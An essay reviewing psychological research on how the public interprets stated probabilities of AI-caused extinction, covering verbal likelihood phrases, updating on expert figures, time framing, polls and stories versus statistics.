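Even when the number is printed beside the words, many readers' answers fall outside the stated range. In the multinational study, 63% of the answers about "very likely (greater than 90%)" did. Disagreement with the scientists shouldn't explain this, because participants were asked what the authors meant. Some people presumably skimmed over the numbers. Others may have taken the boundary as the estimate, since the median answer for "very likely" in the Illinois groups that saw numbers was exactly 90%. Listeners could easily do the same with Hubinger's ">10%" and remember it as "10%", forgetting that the estimate was higher.

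Budescu also proposes redefining the words to fit how people already use them. He and three colleagues asked people what numbers they attach to the phrases in daily use and drew new boundaries from the American answers. When they applied these boundaries to British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences, about 40% fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The gain is modest, and it comes from changing the definitions, since readers didn't understand the sentences any differently. But the change would take little effort, and a writer who knows that the public takes "very unlikely" to mean something like one in three can at least choose another phrase.

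The IPCC has been slow to act on any of this. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how the panel used its scale in three special reports, notes that the panel had not updated its rules since 2010, despite criticism. The panel is now writing its next assessment, and in July 2026 it invited outside experts to review a first draft of the physical science volume.

### How "unlikely" comes to mean "never"

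People asked to translate "unlikely" into a number usually answer around 10–30%. But *Improbable outcomes* (Teigen, Juanchich and Riege, 2013) reports five studies in which people saw how often each outcome occurred, then completed or judged sentences about improbable outcomes. They most often applied the word to outcomes with a frequency of 0%.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, repeated this with climate projections. In one experiment, 481 UK residents saw a chart of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then completed a sentence by filling in an amount. Of those whose sentence began "It is unlikely", 60% chose a rise that no model had produced, compared with 11% of those whose sentence began "There is a small possibility". Misreading the chart did not explain these choices,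 because the 86% of participants who answered all three questions about it correctly chose such values as often as everyone else.

People can misread "possible" in the other direction, as a higher chance than the speaker meant. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier climate study in which participants used "possible" for a sea-level rise of 45 cm, which only 10% of the projections showed. Later the same participants judged that rise to have a 50% chance. Speakers tend to use "possible" for the most extreme thing that might happen, while listeners take it to mean an even chance. These studies did not test "could", the word in Coxon's post, but it is close enough to "possible" that a similar gap seems plausible. An AI researcher who thinks of extinction as the far end of a range of bad outcomes could call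 it possible at 1% and leave some listeners thinking the chance is 50%.

Researchers have found this preference for extremes in British, American and Norwegian samples, with charts, tables and plain text, and at every level of numeracy. However, it is limited to certain words, and "likely" and "probable" bring to mind ordinary outcomes near the middle of the range. When Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen let 114 British residents choose their own words and outcomes, only about 15% of the predictions were about extremes. The finding also concerns quantities such as centimetres of sea level or hours of battery life, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. Studies in which people translate a phrase into a number are therefore probably a better guide to how the public understands "extinction is unlikely".

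Two phrases can convey about the same probability but lead people to think of opposite reasons, for or against an event. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 301 people to choose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. When the sentence began "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose the reason against a flood, that the area is far from the river. When it began "There is a small possibility", only 21% did. People's numerical readings of the two phrases were 19% and 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

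The choice of phrase also affected how much people thought scientists agreed. In a sample of 802 people matched to the UK population, each person read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about warming of 3°C and guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers whose attention went to the event happening |
|---|---|---|
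| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The range of numbers worked much like the positive phrase. People take "10–33%" as news that something might happen, and apparently also as a sign that scientists have worked something out. "Unlikely" seems to come across as one scientist contradicting another. (People do often use it that way in conversation, to cool down someone who is overconfident.)

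Readers' concern did not differ between the four versions. In the next experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" raised more concern than "unlikely", so the evidence on whether wording affects concern is mixed. The phrase mattered most when the projected warming was lower than readers already expected. Someone who expects a lot of warming may take "unlikely" as the view of a fringe sceptic. Wording can also change what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

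### When 50% means "I don't know"

People also sometimes use numbers as words. When surveys ask the public to write down the chance of something fairly rare, such as dying of breast cancer, too many people write 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this surplus to the open-ended question. It vanished in their studies when people had a response scale with the options spelled out. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, explain that these answers reflect the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to say that something could go either way and they have no idea which. They also offer a way to redistribute the surplus 50s over the rest of the scale.

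Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested whether people answer 50% when they don't know the chances. They asked 1,020 people for the chance that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

The surplus matters to anyone who averages p(doom)s. Suppose that nine people in ten think the chance of extinction is 5%, and one in ten writes 50 because they have no idea. The median stays at 5%, but the mean rises to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. That is the kind of gap between mean and median that AI Impacts found among AI researchers, though honest disagreement would produce one too. Some of the Harvard audience's answers of 50% before Soares' talk may have been of this kind. Their survey's fixed options should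 have reduced the problem, but a person with no opinion could still pick the middle one. (Changing the answer buttons has shifted people's AI estimates in other surveys.)

These studies are about people who give a number, and they don't show how listeners interpret it. Some listeners may well take Irving's estimate of about 50% to mean "I don't know", even if Irving meant it as a considered judgement. If so, a researcher who believes the odds are even would do better to say "about one chance in two, and I've thought about it", or to give the reasoning.

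### Telling small chances apart

Surveys of experts and superforecasters differ mostly over small probabilities, which people find hard to judge. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told each participant that a chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million chance of a deadly accident, then asked how safe it seemed. The ratings hardly differed, although the highest chance was a hundred times the lowest. Participants could tell the risks apart only when they were given fairly rich comparisons, with familiar risks at known points on the scale to help them place the plant.

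People seem to have nothing to compare a single small probability with, and two habits make the figure matter even less. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, reviewed research from the 1970s and concluded that people are not inclined to protect themselves voluntarily against very improbable threats, so they tend to treat a tiny chance as zero. But when the outcome is dreadful enough, people may think only about the outcome, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect". Either habit would lead someone to react the same way to a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction as to a 1-in-10,000 risk, by ignoring both or by being horrified by both.

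The chemical-plant result concerns an ordinary industrial hazard and chances far below those in the AI debate. Hubinger's 10% is 10,000 times the highest of the plant figures, and most people can surely tell 10% from 1%. The insensitivity found in the plant study is more relevant to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament in 2022, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, eight times as large, but there is little reason to expect the public to react differently to the two yearly figures. The college graduates in the tournament's side experiment also had little idea where on the scale to start, and their answers fell sharply once they saw the lightning example and a new answer format.

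Breaking a probability into parts may also change how large it seems. Suppose an expert thinks AI could cause extinction in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance, for a total of 10%. Some psychologists have reported that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of each pathway to it, supposedly because the low numbers make the outcome feel unlikely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments, ran six more and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers largely drove the effect. Misunderstanding of the information explains the effect better than a general tendency to judge this way. A speaker who gives the pathways should therefore also state the total, for listeners who won't add them up.

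### Ranges

A range, such as Hinton's 10–20%, seems to combine the advantages of both, since it is more exact than a word but doesn't imply the precision of a single figure. Readers respond to how wide the range is. In the Illinois experiment, Budescu and colleagues gave some volunteers the IPCC's full ranges and others a narrower range within each, five or ten percentage points wide. The volunteers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own, for instance 11 points wide instead of 23 for "very likely". Their ranges fell inside the IPCC's 39% of the time, compared with 22% for the volunteers who saw the full ranges.

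A wide range can make a speaker seem less credible, even though it is more likely than a narrow one to contain the truth. A forecast that the sea will rise by between 20 cm and 1 m is more likely to be right than a forecast of between 50 and 60 cm, but listeners mostly draw the opposite conclusion. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) found in six experiments on climate forecasts that people more readily associate a wide interval with an uncertain forecaster, although the wording of the question can reverse this.

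Those intervals were ranges of outcomes, in centimetres or degrees, whereas Hinton gave a range of probabilities, so the result may not apply exactly to his estimate. If it does, AI researchers will seem less knowledgeable the more honestly they state their uncertainty.

### A year, a decade, a lifetime

The same danger can look negligible or alarming depending on the period. If the chance of an event is p in each year, and stays the same from year to year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

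P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T years. For a flood with a 1% yearly chance, often called a "hundred-year flood", the chance over a thirty-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Taking the Tth root of the chance of getting through all T years safely gives the chance for one year. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years leaves a 90% chance of safety, so the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

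| Period | The same constant risk |
|---|---|
| One day | About 1 in 35,000 |
| One year | 1.05%, or about 1 in 95 |
| Ten years | 10% |
| Thirty years | 27% |

People don't do this sum in their heads, and they react to whichever version they see. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein made the point with seat belts in 1978, when most American drivers did not wear them. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a newspaper article from 1985, gives the chance of dying on any one car trip as about 1 in 4 million, and quotes Slovic saying that Americans make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime. It adds that one person in 140 dies in a car accident, and that one in three is injured badly enough to be disabled for at least a day. (The figures for deaths don't quite fit together. At 1 in 4 million per trip, 50,000 trips would kill about one person in 80.)

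Slovic and colleagues described the danger of driving to some people as the risk of a single trip and to others as the risk over fifty years. Of those who saw the lifetime risk, 39% said they expected to use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who saw the risk per trip. Slovic and Norman Schwalm later made seat-belt advertisements that emphasised lifetime risk and tested them on several hundred volunteers by questionnaire. Both studies recorded what people said, so they can't show whether anyone wore a seat belt more often afterwards.

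Studies of flood insurance offer better evidence, because participants can lose money. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments in which people decided whether to insure against a rare, high-stakes loss. People who saw the cumulative chance of a loss over a longer period, an approach called "broad bracketing", bought more insurance. In real life, this effect might fade as people decide year after year and see that no flood came, but in the experiments it was about as large when people decided repeatedly and learned the outcome each time. However, as the period grew longer, people paid less attention to the size of the cumulative probability.

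The effect of the time span has therefore appeared in different decades and with very different hazards, but all were ordinary ones. Drivers and homeowners face the same small risk again and again, and most have seen someone else suffer the loss. If a longer period works by raising a chance above the level people ignore, it should matter less for a 10% warning than for a 1% one, because few people would round 10% down to zero. It could matter more for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, which sounds negligible when described as 1 in 20,000 a year but may not when described as 1 in 260 within the lifetime of a child born today.

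The calculation also assumes a constant yearly risk. That is reasonable for floods over a few decades but doubtful for AI, where more capable systems could raise the risk and better safety methods or regulation could lower it. A campaigner who turned Hubinger's "over 10% within a decade" into "over 27% within thirty years" would be adding a forecast about the 2040s and 2050s that Hubinger never made.

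## How far a stated number moves the listener's own estimate

A listener who hears Hubinger's ">10%" can ignore it, adopt it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists and economists who study advice describe what happens with a simple rule:

posterior = prior + w × (stated − prior)

The updating weight, w, is how far the listener's estimate moves from their prior toward the stated probability, as a share of the gap between the two. At w = 0 the listener keeps their prior, and at w = 1 they adopt the stated probability. A negative w means their estimate moved away from the stated probability.

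Suppose w, the weight a listener gives to a stated number, is 0.3, and a speaker warns that the chance of extinction is 5%. Someone who thought it was 24% lowers their estimate to 24 + 0.3 × (5 − 24) = 18.3%, so the warning reassures them. Someone who thought it was 1% raises their estimate to 1 + 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 2.2%.

| Listener's prior | After hearing 5% | After hearing 10% | After hearing 50% |
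|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| 11% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 22.7% |
| 24% | 18.3% | 19.8% | 31.8% |

The same arithmetic makes the average effect on an audience hard to interpret. An audience might have a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11% because a minority gives very high numbers. If everyone hears 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, and moves 30% of the way toward it, the mean falls to 21.3% and the median rises to 12.2%. A researcher could then truthfully report that the warning calmed people or that it alarmed them, depending on whether they used the mean or the median.

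A lower bound may not move the listener's estimate at all. Hubinger's ">10%" gives a careful listener whose own estimate is 24% no reason to change it, because 24% is consistent with that bound. If the listener remembers the figure as "10%", they have a reason to lower their estimate.

### How large the weight usually is

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people, from experiments in which a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise their own. People moved 32% of the way toward the other person's estimate when the description of that adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Nothing else about the people or the tasks independently predicted how far people moved.

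A respected speaker therefore moves listeners' estimates more, whether up or down. By these figures, a listener at 24% who hears "10%" drops to 19.5% if the adviser is poor and to 17.3% if the adviser is excellent. Hinton's Nobel Prize would make a 10% estimate more reassuring to people who were already very worried.

A recession forecast is a closer comparison with a catastrophe warning because it also gives the probability of something bad. Roth and Wohlfart (2018) asked Americans how likely a recession was and then showed them a professional forecaster's figure. On average, people moved their estimates about a third of the way toward the forecast. Their initial estimates had been much more pessimistic and much more varied than the professionals' forecasts, so for many of them the forecaster's figure was good news.

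In the published version of the study, Roth and Wohlfart report that participants also revised what they expected for their own finances, and changed their spending plans and stock purchases. So at least some of them had taken the forecast seriously and were not just repeating the number back to the researchers to be agreeable.

A weight of one third makes sense if listeners treat their own belief and the speaker's as two noisy measurements of the same thing. The best way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by its reliability, which gives

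w = (uncertainty of the prior) ÷ (uncertainty of the prior + uncertainty of the stated number)

where uncertainty means the variance, the expected squared error. A listener who thinks the speaker is exactly as reliable as they are should use w = 0.5. A weight of one third fits a listener who assigns the speaker twice their own variance, which is a rather flattering view of oneself when the speaker is a professional forecaster.

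People who know little about a subject should move most, since they are least sure of their existing estimates. A Harvard lecture on AI risk fits this pattern. Kestin and Soares report that after an hour of talk and discussion, 60% of attendees who knew little about the topic raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs.

Listeners have reason to give extinction forecasts less weight than recession forecasts, because recessions are familiar and their forecasters have track records, which extinction forecasters lack. But listeners may not think about this difference.

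### The AI Impacts polls

The best available test on AI risk is small and informal. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round, and reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again.

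People started out quite pessimistic, with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. After reading an argument, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is not adjusted for how much people's answers drift when they answer the same question twice.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, yet it was the third worst at raising estimates. This suggests the ratings are a poor guide to which arguments raise estimates. Some people may have been rating how well the control argued its point about music.

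Individual answers could be just as odd. One participant rated an argument's compellingness four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

The answer format also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some used a slider, and some pressed buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem acceptable. Slider users changed their answers more often, both up and down. Grace points out that it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice, so some of the 35% whose answers moved may not have meant to change them.

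In the first round of AI Impacts' polls, which showed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the overall shift became positive. Forty people are too few to establish much, but newspapers usually print a sceptic's reply with a warning, so the polls without counterarguments probably overstate how much warnings raise estimates.

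#### Why expert opinion came last

Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, and it was the only one built around a stated probability. It told people that experts give substantial credence to extinction. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument's example was 5%, well below many participants' own estimates. If people move towards the number they hear, hearing 5% should lower the estimates of an audience whose mean is 24%. With w = 0.3, the rule predicts a drop of 5.7 points in the mean and 1.8 points in the median.

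That explanation fits the ranking. If it is right, campaigners who cite the 5% median are calming part of their audience. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a range of 0.4% to 5% in its version of the argument.

But the polls are inconclusive. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so a few large changes could have reordered the list. Participants may also have thought little of the experts, or found an appeal to authority less interesting than a story about how things go wrong. The arguments that raised estimates most were about people misusing AI, AI speeding up dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for human control. The answers are public, so anyone could check the explanation by splitting the readers of the expert argument at 5%. If it is right, those who started below 5% should have raised their estimates and those who started above it should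 have lowered them. With about 45 people the check would be rough, but still better evidence than the ranking.

The commenter also suspected that people say a higher number than they believe, since the world would look different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. A 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults is weak evidence of the opposite. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of Americans would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but only 9% said so themselves. They may have understated their own worry or misjudged everyone else's.

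#### The prior depends on the question

The same poll shows how much people's prior estimates depend on the question. In it, 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty, and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. The AI Impacts question set no time limit, asked people to assume very advanced AI, and counted substantial disempowerment as well as extinction, all of which should push answers up.

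Whether Hubinger's warning should raise or lower a listener's estimate depends on which question the listener is answering. The 10% figure is higher than most people's estimate for the next ten years but slightly lower than the AI Impacts median of 11%. If a researcher asks for a listener's prior without specifying a time period and then states a probability for one decade, the stated number could appear to reassure the listener only because the two time periods differ.

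### Correcting people's fear of COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could give people a risk estimate lower than their own and much better founded than any p(doom). Abel, Byker and Carpenter's *Socially Optimal Mistakes?* (2020) asked Americans how many of 1,000 infected people of various ages would die. The mostly young participants greatly overestimated the risk to people under 40 and tended to underestimate it for the old.

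In an experiment in May 2020, researchers showed 193 participants death rates from a recent study based on Chinese data, such as 0.2% for people under 40. Some saw the figures before giving their own estimates and others afterwards. Those who had not yet seen them put the death rate for people under 40 at about 4%, and those who had seen them put it at just under 2%. Seeing the figures therefore moved estimates about half of the way to the stated rate, an updating weight of about (4 − 2) ÷ (4 − 0.2), or 0.53.

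That is a large weight for an advice experiment, but people's final estimates were still ten times the figure they had just read. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the gap, since only 6.8% said the information was not credible and 7.8% said it was not relevant to someone like them.

A better explanation is that people sort probabilities into a few bins. Among participants who gave their estimates before seeing the figures, 43% said afterwards that the risk was about what they had thought, yet their average guess of the risk to people under 50 was around ten times too high. Abel and colleagues suggest that many people call both 0.2% and 2% a "low risk". Someone who does so has no reason to revise a guess of 2% after learning that the real figure is 0.2%. Others were wrong about the direction of their error. Of those who saw only the risk for their own age group and said it was higher than they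 had thought, 72% had overestimated it.

These bins are another reason to doubt that the public would react differently to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. A listener might hear either number, think "small but real", and report the same p(doom) as before.

A number about one risk can also change beliefs about another. People who learned only their own, lower risk from COVID-19 tended to reduce their estimate of the risk to the elderly as well, which made a typical participant's underestimate worse. In an earlier experiment with 928 people, those who learned only their own risk were nine percentage points less likely to finish a video on how to protect old people, a drop of 28%. The drop disappeared when participants also learned the true risk to the elderly. Nobody has tested whether a low figure for human extinction makes people less worried about smaller AI disasters,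 but the COVID-19 results make it plausible.

Learning their own risk did not make participants any less likely to watch a video on protecting themselves. Those who said the risk was higher than they had thought, or who felt dread on reading it, watched more and gave more to a relief fund. But the measured gap between their prior estimate and the true figure predicted little. Believing a threat is worse does not always lead people to take precautions. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) found in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others.

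### A share of experts is not a chance of harm

Climate campaigners often say that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This is the most thoroughly tested number in the field, but it measures agreement among scientists, not the probability of any particular harm.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gave the message to part of an online sample of 10,527 people and compared them with a control group. Before reading anything, participants guessed on average that 84.9% of scientists agreed, so the message had a gap of about twelve points to close. The results get weaker with each step away from the number itself:

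| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. With d = 0.47, a randomly chosen person who read the message has about a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. With d = 0.06, the chance is just under 52%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. The evidence slightly favored no direct effect on support for public action.

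The updating rule applies directly only to the top row, because the message contained a number only for the share of scientists who agree. As the rule predicts, people whose initial guess was lowest changed their estimates most. Getting from "scientists agree" to "this is dangerous" or "the government should act" takes further thinking, which most readers evidently don't do immediately.

Another group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. Adding this figure did not increase worry, belief in a crisis or support for action. The average guess had already been 83.9%, and more than half of participants had guessed 88% or higher, so the figure gave many of them no reason to raise their estimate.

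The sample was well educated and mostly urban, and many participants were already convinced about climate change, which left less room for any message to have an effect. But two earlier meta-analyses found effects of about the same size, so the pattern is probably real. This suggests that publicising researchers' opinions about AI may not by itself change what the public wants.

It is easy to confuse the share of experts who see a danger with the probability they give it. Suppose that in one field 100 experts all put the chance of disaster at 10%, while in another ten experts are certain of disaster and ninety are certain there will be none. The average estimate is 10% in both, so a listener who hears only the average can't tell whether every expert sees some danger or only one in ten does.

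Readers can easily confuse the share of experts who hold a view with the probability those experts assign, because headlines about AI surveys often contain both numbers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. A hurried reader could think experts put the chance at 38%. The 97% figure quoted for climate scientists measures agreement on a fact about the present, whereas the AI researchers disagreed widely about a future event. The closest accurate equivalent for AI is that at least half of the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 5% or more, which is much harder to turn into a slogan.

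### Hearing several speakers

Most people who hear one p(doom) now hear others too. Someone who followed the news in September 2026 could have seen Hubinger's "over 10%", Hinton's 10–20% and Williams's 70% within a few weeks.

When people get several numerical forecasts, they usually average them. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people combine verbal forecasts differently. When two advisers both call an event "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports one such comparison, about whether a stock will rise. After two forecasts of 60–69%, most listeners also estimated 60–69%, but after two of "rather likely", many chose "quite likely" or "very likely". Similarly, two forecasts of "rather unlikely" led to estimates of "quite unlikely".

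The reason is unclear. According to Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations but found no strong evidence for any single one. They doubt that people think a second verbal forecast adds more information than a second numerical one.

Whether a listener should average speakers' estimates or add up their evidence depends on where the speakers got that evidence. Suppose a disaster initially seems to have a 1% chance, and two analysts with completely separate evidence each arrive at 10%. Each analyst's evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, multiplying them by 11. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 121, to 121:99, which is a 55% chance. If both analysts instead relied on the same report, the chance stays at 10%.

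AI researchers share most of their evidence and know each other's numbers, so they are much closer to the second situation. A listener who hears five of them say "about 10%" should end up only a little above 10%. Averaging works fairly well here, though probably by luck. Strueder and Windschitl note that, in past research on numerical forecasts, people often paid little attention to whether their advisers were independent.

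Averaging works badly when speakers' estimates are far apart. The mean of LeCun's "effectively zero" and Yampolskiy's 99% is about 50%, which neither would accept and which people also write down when they have no idea.

Repeating a number can raise a listener's estimate only as far as that number, while repeating a warning in words has no such limit. A listener who starts at 1%, hears 10% from one speaker after another and moves 30% of the remaining distance each time (w = 0.3) goes to 3.7%, then 5.6%, then 6.9%, and reaches 8.5% after the fifth speaker. In practice they would probably move more slowly, since the climate message had less effect on people who already knew it.

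Many of the warnings that followed Coxon's post used words rather than numbers. Axios quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as writing that if people build superintelligence without better alignment "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that in that case "most people could die". A reader who sees a dozen such statements may add them up and end the month more alarmed than any of the writers. However, the experiments tested phrases such as "rather likely", and a dozen statements that something "could" happen may only convince the reader that it is possible.

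### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated probability of an AI catastrophe while keeping the rest of the message the same. The closest one varied the date by which experts expected AI to threaten jobs. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about AI taking people's jobs (UC Merced, 2025). Some read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, others in 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

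UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry, and that support for policies to help displaced workers hardly changed. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". Another possibility is that many participants found the nearest date, 2026, too implausible to take seriously because it was less than three years away. If so, listeners give a claim less weight the further it is from what they already believe, and Yampolskiy's 99% might move a sceptic less than Hubinger's 10%. That is a guess, since the study concerned jobs and dates.

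A climate experiment may help show how far scientists' projections move people's own estimates. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a plan to recruit 10,000 Americans, ask what they believe and what they think scientists project, and show some of them the actual projections. They planned to test whether the effect depends on participants' prior beliefs. The projections should reassure any participants who expect worse outcomes than scientists do. The trial is registered to end in January 2027.

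The AI version of this experiment would be simple to run. Two randomly assigned groups would hear the same warning with different numbers. Because the groups start with the same priors on average, the difference between their average posteriors should equal w, the weight listeners give the stated number, times the difference between the two numbers.

If listeners give a stated number a weight (w) of 0.3, the average estimates of a group told 10% and a group told 1% should differ by only 2.7 points. Answers to this question tend to vary widely. If their standard deviation is 25 points, a reliable test needs about 1,350 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers also measure people's estimates beforehand. Telling the groups 10% and 50% should produce a difference of 12 points, which would take only about 70 people in each group to detect.

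## Stories, scenarios and incidents compared with numbers

In most experiments on stated numbers, people give a new estimate within minutes of seeing the number. A warning about the next ten years has to be remembered for longer, and people forget numbers quickly, which is one reason to tell a story instead. There is decent evidence that people remember stories better and that stories affect what they intend to do, but much weaker evidence that stories change how likely they think an event is.

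### What people remember a day later

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) used reviews of imaginary products to measure forgetting. For each of three products, participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, and accurate guesses improved their odds of winning $30. Participants knew that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

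For one product they then read a statistic, for instance that 4 of 13 randomly drawn reviews were positive. For another they read a story, which told them that one randomly drawn review was, say, negative, and then described the reviewer's evening at a sushi restaurant with stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third product they got no information. A day later they guessed again from memory. The 2022 working paper by Graeber and colleagues gives these results for 985 people:

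| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, straight after reading | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average shift from 50%, one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost in a day | 73% | 32% |
| People who remembered the type of information and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had the larger effect at first, as it should have, since it usually summarized many reviews while the story described one. By the next day, the story had more than twice the effect of the statistic. Only 7% of people could recall the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned some detail of the story unprompted.

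If the effect of a stated probability of extinction faded at the same rate, a listener who starts at 1%, hears 10% and closes 30% of the gap would go to 3.7% and be back at about 1.7% the next day. After an equally persuasive story, they would still be at 2.8%. The effect probably fades more slowly in reality, because people remember a warning about their own death better than a count of restaurant reviews, and the news repeats the warning. But an experiment that measures estimates only once, right after the message, will still overstate the number's lasting effect.

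Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which similar memories get confused with one another. "4 of 13" is easier to confuse with the count for another product than a story about bad sushi is. Their other experiments support this explanation. The advantage of stories grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. Among people who remembered the type and direction of what they had read, stories and statistics lasted about equally well, so the advantage lies almost entirely in whether people remember the information at all. Someone who hears several p(doom)s within a few weeks could also confuse the numbers, and might well remember only that some AI researchers are worried.

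Imagining an example can partly keep a statistic's effect from fading. When Graeber and colleagues asked people to imagine a typical review while they read the statistic, their first guesses stayed the same, but the statistic had more effect a day later. A speaker could similarly give listeners something to picture along with the number.

An older experiment reached the opposite conclusion about whether the effects of stories or statistics last longer. In *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, people read one message, which used either a story or statistics and was either vivid or plain, and reported their beliefs immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Statistics persuaded more than stories. Both vivid and plain statistics still had an effect after 48 hours, and vivid statistics still had one after a week. The two results may be compatible if people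 forget numbers because of interference from similar information, since people in the older experiment read only one message. In that case, the product experiment would be a better guide to the effects of a month of news about AI, and the older one to those of a single leaflet.

### Beliefs, attitudes and intentions

Several meta-analyses have compared narrative and statistical messages, and they reach different conclusions about which is more persuasive overall. Much of the difference disappears when beliefs, attitudes and intentions are analyzed separately.

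*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, which discusses implications for health campaigns, reports that statistics have more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives have more effect on intentions. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and later. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, reviewed film, television and radio and found 14 experimental comparisons between a narrative and a plain message with the same content.

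| Meta-analysis | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Statistics stronger | Statistics stronger | Narratives stronger |
| Oschatz and Marker | No difference | Narratives stronger | Narratives stronger |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

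None of the three found that narratives change beliefs, such as a person's p(doom), more than numbers do. A campaigner who wants people to raise their estimates therefore has little reason to expect more from a story than from a number. The case for using a story is better when the goal is to get people to sign something, but there are few comparisons, and Rahmani and colleagues say they lack the statistical power to settle the question.

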